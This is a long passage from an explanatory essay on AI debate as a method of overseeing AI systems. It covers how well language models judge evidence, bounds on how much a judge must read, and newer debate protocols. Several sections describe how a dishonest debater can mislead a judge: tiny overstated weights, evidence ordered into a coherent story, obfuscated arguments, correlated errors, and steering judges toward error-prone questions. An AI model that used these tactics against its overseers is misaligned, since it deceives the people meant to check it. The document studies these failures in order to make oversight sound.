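The closest test of an AI judge facing accumulated evidence comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built 96,000 test cases from published data. Each case has a hypothesis, typically that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model receives up to sixteen related results, such as the effect of a similar drug or of the same drug on other cells, and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a real experiment whose result the model is not given. Half of the hypotheses are true.

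Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, two leading models of mid-2026, were fairly good at telling likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. When one true and one false hypothesis were picked at random, each model gave the true one the higher probability about three-quarters of the time. But the probabilities were poor. Igoe and colleagues graded them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that.

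The models tended to state probabilities that were too low. How much this matters depends on what the debaters disagree about. If they defend rival hypotheses, the judge only has to rank the hypotheses. If one debater says a hypothesis is true and the other says it is false, the judge has to decide whether the evidence makes it more than 50% likely. As judges in such debates, the models would have rejected too many true hypotheses.

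Igoe and colleagues also revealed the findings one at a time and measured in decibans how far each one moved the model. If a finding moves a model by 5 decibans, the actual odds that such hypotheses turn out true should also rise by 5 decibans. Every model they tested moved further than the outcomes justified. The worst was Qwen3, an open model, when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates were about eight times too large. The models had also started with too little belief in the hypotheses.

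Qwen3 also failed a test of whether its weights added up. The weight it gave to a pair of matching findings, one for a hypothesis and one against it, should have equaled the sum of the weights it gave them separately. The two figures differed by 7.5 decibans, more than the combined weight of four of the weak findings in the earlier example. In the drug data, Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across the whole genome than to specific measurements that biologists considered more relevant.

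Training removed much of this error. Igoe and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 for good Brier scores, and one trained version came close to giving each finding the right weight. Another version was best at predicting which hypotheses were true but still overreacted to individual findings, so a judge can predict well overall while misweighing individual pieces of evidence. When they trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it was still roughly calibrated but had lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may be less impressive than it looks, because half of the hypotheses in every area were true, and the model could have learned just that.

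### Too much or too little

Other experiments have found errors in different directions. *BayesBench*, by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), adapts the poker-chip experiment to language models. Seven open models saw a hundred flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicted the next flip after each one. Small models stayed too close to 50%, like Edwards's subjects, while larger models often went too far towards certainty. Some of the smaller models also gave noticeably different answers to the same flips depending on whether they arrived one by one or in a single message.

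The 2025 paper *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that every model tested updated its beliefs too little, and that larger models followed the theorem more closely. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested a wide range of problems and concluded that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update. These experiments used different models and elicited beliefs in different ways, so no single correction, such as doubling every update, would suit all of them.

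A judge whose errors all went in one direction would be fairly harmless, for the same reason that a conservative reader often reaches the right verdict. A judge that treats the two sides differently is much worse. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, describes a model that answered questions and then received advice. The model changed its confidence by about 1.1 times as much as an ideal reasoner would when the advice agreed with its answer, and by 2.6 times as much when the advice disagreed.

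Suppose a judge with that weakness has accepted ten of the weak findings and then hears one opposing finding worth 10 decibans. The claim should still be about 85% probable, but if the judge gives the opposing finding 2.6 times its proper weight, the judge's estimate drops to 13%. The experiment measured reactions to advice rather than to scientific findings, so the exact factor may not carry over. But debate consists largely of objections, and a debater whose case rests on many findings gives the opponent the most to object to.

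Balanced evidence can also override a model's prior belief. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a paper on automated research, describes a test in which a model with a strong prior belief received 25 facts for a hypothesis and 25 against. If the facts are equally strong, they cancel, and the model's confidence should stay roughly where it started. Instead, it fell to 51%. A separate calculation that combined the prior belief with the model's reading of the facts gave 74%. The model again seems to have averaged the evidence, giving its prior little weight against the fifty new facts.

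The order of the evidence also affects judgments, although it doesn't change the product of the likelihood ratios. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, a 2026 paper, had language models act as jurors. The models departed from Bayesian updating even when instructed to follow it. When instructed to look for the best explanation, they convicted more often if the evidence came in an order that made a coherent story. A debater who chooses the order could exploit this without saying anything false.

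### Choosing between research proposals

Many of the questions for which people would want AI debate can't be settled by an experiment. For instance, the choice between two research projects depends on many modest considerations, and nobody can look up which is more worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can make such choices about AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, the model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

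The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' judgments 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were close to chance, although both were among the strongest models at other work. Because there were only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points.

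To obtain the human figure, ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences across the full set of proposals agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held confidently after discussion. It reached 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and included pairs on different questions. The human figure therefore describes how often experts agree on fairly clear cases after discussion.

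Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

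Fable 5 improved with more thinking, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the test gave nobody enough information to judge well. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is fair, but a judge who can read only a little faces similar limits.

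On this test, newer models did not clearly agree with experts more than older ones did. Fable 5 was the only model that Baig and colleagues could distinguish from guessing, and only narrowly, although they also tested later models such as Opus 5. But the labels are opinions, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right.

### What a longer context would fix

An AI judge with a long context would largely solve the problem of reading too little. Two hundred findings at a page each would fill a fairly short book, and current models can process a whole book at once. Some questions would still be too big, such as those that depend on the raw data behind thousands of papers. Someone also has to decide whether to trust the AI judge, which is difficult for a person who has read only ten of the two hundred findings.

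A judge can read all the evidence and still combine it badly. In the biology test, the models were given every finding, yet their probabilities were no better than answering 50% every time. A partial remedy, proposed by Edwards in the 1960s, is to have the judge assess each finding separately and have a program multiply the assessments. The program does the arithmetic correctly, gets the same result whatever the order of the findings, and does not average them. *AutoDiscovery* similarly combines the prior and the evidence outside the model.

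It can't correct the judge's weights, though, and small errors in the same direction compound over many findings. If a judge reads twenty ratios of 1.5 as 1.2, the total comes to about 38 to 1 instead of 3,325 to 1. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A judge who gives a ratio of 1.5 to twenty worthless findings ends up 99.97% sure of a claim that has no evidence behind it. Overreacting slightly to one weak finding does little harm, but a judge who reads two hundred of them has to be almost free of that bias.

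Training can reduce it, as it did for Qwen3, but requires claims whose truth is already known. Irving and colleagues proposed training a stand-in judge on human verdicts. That judge could well learn to be conservative, to average and to count repeated reports twice, because the people it imitates do so.

Overlap between items is the problem that more reading could make worse, since a longer file usually contains more repetition. Suppose the twenty findings come from only four datasets, and within each dataset the later findings add nothing to the first. The claim is then about 84% probable, but a judge who counts all twenty separately is again 99.97% sure. Telling the judge to count each source once is only a rough remedy. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) examines that instruction in cases where two sources each produce three reports. If the reports are noisy, another report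 from the same source still adds a little evidence, which the judge loses by ignoring it.

A stronger model given all the documents should be good at spotting overlap that the documents disclose. It could match expert names, datasets and citations across hundreds of papers faster than any person. But if two laboratories bought the same contaminated reagent and neither paper mentions the supplier, the model could read both papers in full and still count them as independent.

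## How little must the judge read in principle?

A judge can settle a dispute about what most of 1,024 studies found by reading only 17 bits, provided that both debaters know every study, everyone accepts the rule for combining them, and the judge never misreads anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved the general result in February 2026. Limited reading time therefore doesn't by itself prevent a correct verdict on accumulated evidence, but the assumption of error-free reading is hard to defend when the evidence consists of many small weights.

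### The fewest bits

The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate about it correctly. The answer is yes or no and depends on *n* bits of input, such as one bit per study recording whether that study supports the claim. The judge may read any bit of the input or of what the debaters write, and may choose each bit based on those already read. A judging method is correct only if the honest debater can always win, whatever the opponent writes. The measure doesn't count how much the debaters write, because human time is the scarce resource.

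Suppose that each of the 1,024 studies could tip the result in some situation. The judge reads one bit per look and always looks first at the same place. The second look can go to one of two places, depending on the first bit, and the third to one of four, so ten looks can reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 places. At least one study would be out of reach, so the judge needs at least 11 bits. In general, the minimum is about log₂ *n*. Choosing the bits at random hardly helps, since even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log₂ *n* − 3.

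If the rule is that every study must support the claim, 11 bits are also enough. The debater who disputes the claim uses ten bits to name one study that doesn't support it, and the judge looks at that study.

### Pointing to an error

A majority rule needs a different method. No single study settles the matter, so the judge checks the counting. Any count can be laid out as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If we allow 16 gates per study for adding up the votes and comparing the total with 512, the circuit has 16 × 1,024 = 2¹⁴ gates.

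Suppose that only 500 studies support the claim, but one debater, Alice, says that most do. The debate then goes as follows.

1. Alice writes out the value of every gate, 16,384 bits in all.
2. Her opponent, Bob, points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. Its position takes 14 bits to write.
3. The judge reads those 14 bits, then the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which makes 17.
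4. If the gate should have given a different value, Bob wins.

If Alice's claim is false, Bob always has something to point to. If she works out every gate correctly, the last one contradicts her claim. If she writes "majority" at the end, at least one step must be wrong. When Alice is telling the truth, every gate is right and Bob has nothing to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, but neither debater questions the other, so "pointing to an error" describes it better.

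The same method works for any circuit, and the judge reads at most log(circuit size) + 3 bits. With sixteen gates per study, judging the accumulation takes at most six bits more than judging the rule that every study must agree. Sixteen is a generous allowance. Elsewhere in the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow five gates per vote for a majority, which would reduce the total by one bit. The judge reads two studies at most, and usually none, because most gates take their inputs from other gates. The judge would reach the correct verdict but learn almost nothing about the studies.

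Pointing to an error also works for much harder questions. In 2018, Irving and colleagues showed that perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE with a judge whose working time grows only polynomially with the question's length, *n*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. In the new construction, Alice also writes out every step the judge would have taken to read the whole debate and decide it, and Bob points to an error in those steps. If there are *n*³ steps, the judge reads only about 3 log *n* bits.

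The questions that a debate can settle with the judge reading O(log *n*) bits, or at most a fixed multiple of log *n*, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE with some fixed advice for each length of question. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits, which is close to the minimum. A judge whose working took *n*³ steps would need to read about 63 bits by this method. It would be hard to prove that an ordinary problem needs many more bits than the minimum, because a proof that some problem in NP needs log *n* + 6 bits would also show that any circuit solving it needs at least 8*n* gates. The best such bound the paper cites is about 5*n*.

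In an older result, the judge reads even less of the debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagined a busy voter who catches only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates follow the right format and the voter picks the bits at random, a fixed number of bits is enough for any problem in PSPACE, with a small chance of error. This is compatible with the log *n* minimum because the fixed number counts only bits of the debate, not the voter's reading of the question. When the question is what 1,024 studies show, the studies are part of the question, and reading them takes most of the time.

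### Halving the total

Irving and colleagues described a simpler method in their 2018 paper, with the example of counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half where it is. They keep splitting the disputed range in this way until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

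With 1,024 studies this takes ten rounds. Suppose Alice claims that 530 support the claim, when the truth is 500. The debate might go like this:

| Studies in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 530 | 500 | 30 |
| 512 | 265 | 248 | 17 |
| 256 | 133 | 124 | 9 |
| 128 | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| 64 | 33 | 30 | 3 |
| 32 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
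| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The judge looks at the last study, sees that it does not support the claim, and rules for Bob. A judge who reads all of Alice's counts and Bob's choices reads 76 bits, plus one for the study. That is more than the 17 bits of the other method, but Alice states only eleven numbers. Halving therefore still works when the full count would be too long to write out, as it would be for the primes.

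Halving is already in commercial use. When computers on the blockchain network Arbitrum disagree about the result of a computation, they keep splitting the dispute until one step is left, which the system can check by itself. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* explains this procedure, which Arbitrum says has been live on its main network since February 2025. The procedure suits a blockchain because every step follows an exact rule and nobody has to exercise judgment.

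### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that the judge learns the result of applying an agreed rule to an agreed list of studies. The 1,024 studies are fixed before the debate begins, and both debaters see all of them. But whoever draws up the list can still leave out the studies that hurt one side, and checking the count would not reveal the omission.

The rule is also fixed in advance, and if it is a bad rule, a judge who follows it correctly will reach the wrong answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider AI systems that do safety research and then combine many results into an estimate of whether the next system is safe. The results share assumptions and methods, and mistakes about how much they overlap could make the estimate badly wrong even if every result is right. Bowkis and colleagues say debate has no good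 solution to this yet. Under a rule that treats the results as independent, Bob would look for a faulty gate and find none.

The debaters in the theorem also have unlimited computing power. Bob hardly needs it for a simple count, since he can find the faulty gate by checking each gate in turn. In harder problems, finding an error can take far more work than making one, which matters for real debaters because their computing power is limited.

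### Errors too small to notice

The remaining assumption is that the judge reads each item without error. The theorem represents each study as one bit, but in practice that bit stands for someone's opinion on whether the study is sound and supports the claim, and forming that opinion could take days.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat such opinions as random because people disagree. In their example, an AI model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The model must leave out studies with clear flaws, and it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in one particular study. If its opponent objects, human raters read only that study instead of the whole literature, and the model wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw.

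Small errors can defeat this kind of check. Suppose Alice presents 200 conditionally independent findings that are worthless as evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1. She overstates the weight of each, which is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, by 0.05, so she reports a ratio of about 1.051. She adds the weights correctly and gets 200 × 0.05 = 10. Since *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000, a claim that started at even odds ends at about 22,000 to 1.

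No judge can tell a ratio of 1.051 from a ratio of 1, so whichever finding Bob points to, the judge accepts Alice's figure. Repeatedly halving the set of findings doesn't help him either. The total is too high by 10, the sum over half the findings by 5, and the sum over a quarter by 2.5, but when a single finding is left the error is only 0.05. In the count of studies, the error could never fall below one whole study, which the judge could see. Bob could fairly complain that Alice's total depends on distinctions too fine for anyone to make, but he can't win on that point with either method.

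The 2023 paper recognises that in a procedure with *T* steps, changes of about 1/*T* in people's answers can add up to a different verdict. Its theorem therefore covers only procedures in which a small shift in every answer changes the probability of the verdict by at most *K* times as much, and the number of human judgments the judge needs grows with *K*². The constants are also so large that the protocol, as written, requires tens of millions of judgments of the disputed step even when *K* is 1, though proofs of this kind rarely try to keep such numbers small. Asking more people averages out random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a slight bias that they all share.

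A different remedy addresses large errors on a few questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes letting Bob replace the judge's answers on a small fraction of all the questions the judge might face. Alice should then win only if her argument still holds after the changes. If Bob could change 5% of the answers about the 1,024 studies, he could flip 51 of them. That would reduce a true majority of 530 to 479, which is less than half, but a true majority of 620 would still be a majority at 569.

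This protects the judge from a few bad mistakes, but not from 200 tiny ones. The post also points out that trained debaters might steer the judge towards the questions that people get wrong, making errors that are rare in ordinary life common in debates. A commenter asked how to measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Otherwise, researchers might have to raise the permitted error rate until debate stopped being useful and then lower it a little, which the reply conceded "isn't amazing".

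### Concepts the judge lacks

A judge may also be unable to follow the step in dispute. The commenter bhauth raised this objection on LessWrong in 2024, below the post *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, with the example of an inventor who shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs something in, the box does produce a little electricity, and your boss is impressed. According to bhauth, without concepts such as potential energy and entropy, you can't conclude from a practical number of experiments that no such machine can work. A judge who lacks these concepts would have to consider every type of machine separately, and no short list of checks covers them all.

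Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that debate is meant to produce good verdicts without giving the judge an understanding of the subject. You could break your argument into the claims that energy is conserved, that electricity is a form of energy and that the box has no infinite source of it. If the inventor disputes the first, you could divide it into further claims, for example that physicists have tested the principle many times and that the confirming results outweigh the others. Shah thought the debate would probably reach something concrete fairly quickly.

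bhauth wanted to rule out appeals to scientific consensus, and asked what happens if the judge wants to know what energy is and nobody can explain it. Shah did not expect the gap between judge and debaters to be that large, given unlimited time for explanation, and wanted to keep it small by having each generation of AI systems help supervise a slightly stronger one. bhauth answered that gaps of this size are common even between people.

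Shah is right that the judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument, and the 17-bit method shows how far this can go. But the judge does need to understand the step in dispute. If the inventor accepts that every past test confirmed the principle and denies only that tests on pendulums and steam engines are evidence about the box, the judge needs to understand why they are. That is hard without the concept of energy. Unlimited explanation might teach the judge the concept, but the judge in these debates has little time.

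## Can a debate check a sample of the evidence instead of all of it?

A debate can check a few randomly chosen pieces of evidence and still catch most false claims if the evidence strongly favors one side. If two-thirds of the papers on a question are said to support a claim, the claim can be false only if at least a quarter of those papers are bad, so a random check has a fair chance of finding one. Sampling doesn't reduce the amount of checking needed when the evidence is closely balanced or when every step of an argument has to hold.

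The methods in the last section depend on Bob finding Alice's error. In some arguments, both debaters may know there is an error somewhere, but neither can find it.

### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why recursion looked promising. An AI system might answer a question in 1,000 steps, each of which has to be broken into 1,000 smaller ones before a person can follow it. A person would then have a million steps to check. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out the first 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in all. This shortcut depends on Bob choosing the right step.

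Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make that choice impossible. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. The honest debater cites a fast test that shows the number is not prime without finding its factors, and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, and so must be prime.

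At least one of those two statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If they could, they could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers of this size. If the dishonest debater divides the range into 1,000 parts instead, at most two of them contain a factor, so a random choice picks a false statement at most once in 500 tries. This is an obfuscated argument, which means it is known to contain an error but neither debater can find it with reasonable effort.

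The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The two situations look much alike to the judge. In both, one debater says that a long argument holds, the other says that it probably has a flaw, and the step that the judge checks nearly always turns out to be fine.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof is much easier than factoring. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be evidence that there isn't one. But they also describe a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. Exactly one of them is false, because logicians count an "if" statement as false only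 when its first part is true and its second part is false. The debater then replaces each of the two with a pair of its own. For A, the debater picks a new statement B and asserts both "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then so is A". This pair implies A. If A is true, both are true, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false. The debater does the same for "if A, then F" with another new statement, and keeps going. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of which is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether the chosen statements are true can't tell which one it is.

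People used similar tactics in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, which included problems about icebergs and a circular train track. The honest arguments were not obviously different. In two examples, less than half of the honest argument took about 30 statements. The widest disagreement over any final statement was roughly 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

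Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if choosing steps at random would expose its flaws. This requires the argument to be either small enough for a random search to find a single error, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many errors. They thought many important decisions had no argument of either kind.

One attempted remedy was to test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a version in which Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can expose a bluff. This works only when Bob can produce problems together with their solutions, which he can't do for some problems built on cryptographic hash functions. Alice can also admit that she doesn't know the answer,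 and Bob would then have to show that his question is only as hard as the ones she claims to have answered.

### An opponent who gives probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the error. The debate goes as follows.

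1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His estimate for one may depend on the answers to others.
4. A computer draws an answer, true or false, for every subclaim at the odds Bob has given, and the aggregation rule turns those answers into a verdict on the claim.
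5. If Alice said that Bob's figure was too low, she earns the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) minus that figure. If she said it was too high, she earns the figure minus the verdict. If she said it was about right, she earns nothing.
6. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
7. In the last round the judge decides the remaining claim directly, and this decision replaces the drawn verdict in step 5.

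Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's decision at the end counts most. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if an answer drawn at random using Bob's opening odds matches hers.

Suppose a claim is true because two-thirds of a large set of papers support it, but Bob gives it a probability of only 30%. Alice says this is too low. If Bob now gives correct estimates for the papers, the majority rule returns "true" and Alice earns 0.7 times the stake. To avoid this loss, Bob has to make the draws come out "false" 70% of the time. The least conspicuous way is to reject a random quarter of the supporting papers in 70% of the draws, which makes his estimate for each supporting paper 17.5 points too low. Alice then picks one of these papers. If the stakes have grown fourfold, Bob loses as much on this 17.5-point error as he would have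 lost on the original 70-point error, so he gains nothing by postponing his loss.

If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, Bob can reverse the verdict by rejecting a single paper in each draw. His lie of 70 points, spread over the 50 papers, becomes an error of 1.4 points on each, and a fourfold increase in the stakes doesn't make up for that reduction. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the verdict, though stopping her from lying doesn't require stability.

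In July 2026 the protocol's designers corrected their definition of stability, which had overlooked errors that occur together. The original definition covered only estimates that stay close to the truth whatever answers the computer has already drawn, but Bob can give estimates that don't. Suppose that 100 subclaims are all true, and Bob gives the first a probability of 99%. If the computer draws "true" for it, he gives each of the other 99 a probability of 100%, and if it draws "false", he gives them 0%. Averaged over the draws, his estimate for every subclaim is 99%, one percentage point too low. But there is a 1% chance that all the answers are false, which makes the majority verdict wrong.

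If his errors had been independent, a 1% error on each subclaim would almost never have reversed a majority of 100. The original definition required errors to shrink between the subclaims and the verdict, which in effect assumed something like independence. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, which are the probabilities Bob gives to each subclaim, averaged over the possible answers to the others. If no marginal probability is wrong by more than some amount, then however Bob correlates his errors, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most ρ times that amount, where ρ is the argument's sensitivity. The sensitivity is at least 1, because Bob can always arrange to be wrong about everything at once.

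When Alice is lying, Bob protects himself by admitting uncertainty. If she claims that none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor of RSA-2048, he can give each range about a one in 1,000 chance of containing one. Whichever range she picks, he is almost certainly wrong by only that much, so she gains very little. If she hides the error again in the next round, the chance he gives can be about a thousand times smaller.

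The proof for arguments in general is less practical. It shows that Bob has a strategy whose probabilities Alice can't distinguish from the truth, but it constructs that strategy by repeatedly using the correct answers, which Bob doesn't have. The size of the strategy also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims offered at once. For 99 papers, one factor in the published bound is 2¹⁹⁸, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹. Alice could divide the papers into small groups, but the majority result across groups can differ from the majority result across all the papers.

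Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with this protocol, using questions about long passages of text. Their models had between one and eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training barely changed the prover. Subclaims often drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, rather than the scale of the experiment, and they don't think the results refute the protocol. But they also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, so scale is hard to rule out. They did not test obfuscated arguments.

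### Letting chance choose

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob gives no probabilities and picks the disputed subclaim at random.

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't produce her stated verdict under the aggregation rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above a limit fixed in advance, she loses.
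4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, and Alice defends her answer to it in the same way.
5. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides the subclaim that is left. Alice wins if her answer to it was correct.

The draw does not always treat subclaims equally, because some errors matter more than others. Bob gives each subclaim a number of points, tᵢ, by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

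minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

Each subclaim i gets tᵢ points, which can't be negative. If reversing Alice's answers to a set of subclaims would overturn the verdict, that set must have at least 1 point in total. The smallest total across all subclaims that meets these conditions is ρ. Bob uses points that add up to ρ and draws each subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ.

Suppose a claim holds if a shared dataset is genuine and at least five of nine analyses of it are sound, and Alice says the dataset is genuine and all nine analyses are sound. A fake dataset would overturn the verdict by itself, so the dataset needs a full point. Overturning it through the analyses takes five errors, so each analysis needs a fifth of a point. The total is 1 + 9/5 = 2.8, so Bob draws the dataset 36% of the time and each analysis about 7% of the time.

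If Alice's verdict is false, some of her answers must be false too, and correcting all of them would overturn it. Her false answers therefore have at least 1 point among them. Since the whole argument has at most ρ points, the draw hits a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend that false answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After *d* levels,

probability that Alice loses ≥ (1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d)

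An honest Alice whose argument passes the sensitivity test always wins, because every answer Bob could draw is correct. For the same reason, letting Bob depart from the random draw when he sees a particular error can't hurt her.

Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false. A commenter asked what happens in the earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol assumes two debaters of similar ability, so that Bob knows what Alice knows. A random draw doesn't need that assumption, because it catches Alice just as often if she knows much more than Bob.

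The guarantee is stronger in two other ways. First, in prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on how Alice lies, possibly in a complicated way. Under the new protocol, following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy, one that works whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Second, the new guarantee is worst-case, meaning it holds for each question separately, while the earlier theorem covers only average performance over a collection of questions, so Alice might still be dishonest on a small fraction of them.

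The drawback is that Bob hardly argues any more. When Alice's argument is too complicated for him to find a flaw, he is in effect an auditor checking pieces of evidence at random.

### Two-thirds of the papers, or 50 out of 99

Li and colleagues illustrate the protocol with their majority vote over published papers. Suppose the literature is large and Alice says that a share *s* of the papers both hold up and support the claim. If the claim is false, no more than half of them do, so she has misdescribed at least *s* − 1/2 of the literature. All of those papers are on her list of supporters. A random paper from that list is therefore misdescribed with probability at least (*s* − 1/2)/*s*, and the sensitivity is the inverse of this:

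ρ = s / (s − 1/2)

| Share said to support the claim | ρ | Chance that one check catches a false claim | Checks for a 99% chance | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.25 | at least 44% | 8 | 11 |
| 2/3 | 4 | at least 25% | 17 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 6 | at least 17% | 26 | 216 |
| 0.51 | 51 | at least 2% | 233 | 132,651 |

If two-thirds of the papers support the claim, ten checks catch a false claim about 94% of the time, whether the literature contains 300 papers or 30,000. Each clean check is weak evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of at least 4/3, or 1.25 decibans. We can add the decibans from each check because Bob makes each draw independently, even if the papers share data or methods.

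The formula is only approximate for small literatures. If Alice says that *m* out of an odd number *n* of papers support the claim, the exact value of ρ is *m*/(*m* − (*n* − 1)/2). For 50 out of 99 papers, this gives ρ = 50, and Bob would need 228 random checks to have a 99% chance of finding a single bad paper. Reading all 50 would take less work and settle the matter.

Chains of steps are just as unsuitable for sampling. A chain of 20 steps has ρ = 20. If one step is wrong, a judge needs 90 random checks to have a 99% chance of finding it, while reading every step takes only 20.

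Sampling works much better for the twenty weak findings from the start, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose the judge starts from even odds and will accept the claim at odds of 19 to 1 or better. Eight sound findings are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. If Alice says that all twenty are sound and the claim still falls short of the standard, at least thirteen of them must be worthless. One random check then has at least a 65% chance of catching her, and three checks raise that to about 96%. This assumes that the findings are conditionally independent and that the judge can tell a ratio of 1.5 from a ratio of 1. A sample also can't show which findings Alice left off the list.

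Alice can lose a close case even when she is honest. Suppose the limit on ρ is 4 and 51% of the papers support the claim. If she reports 51%, she fails the sensitivity test and loses. If she raises the figure to 90% to pass the test, about 43% of the papers on her list are misdescribed, and Bob will soon draw one. She can't win by denying the claim either, because that would be false. So when Alice wins repeatedly, the judge has good reason to believe her, but when she fails the sensitivity test, the judge learns only that her argument was fragile. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since we should distrust any argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgments. Scientists who combine published studies often apply a similar test by dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

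### Several levels of argument

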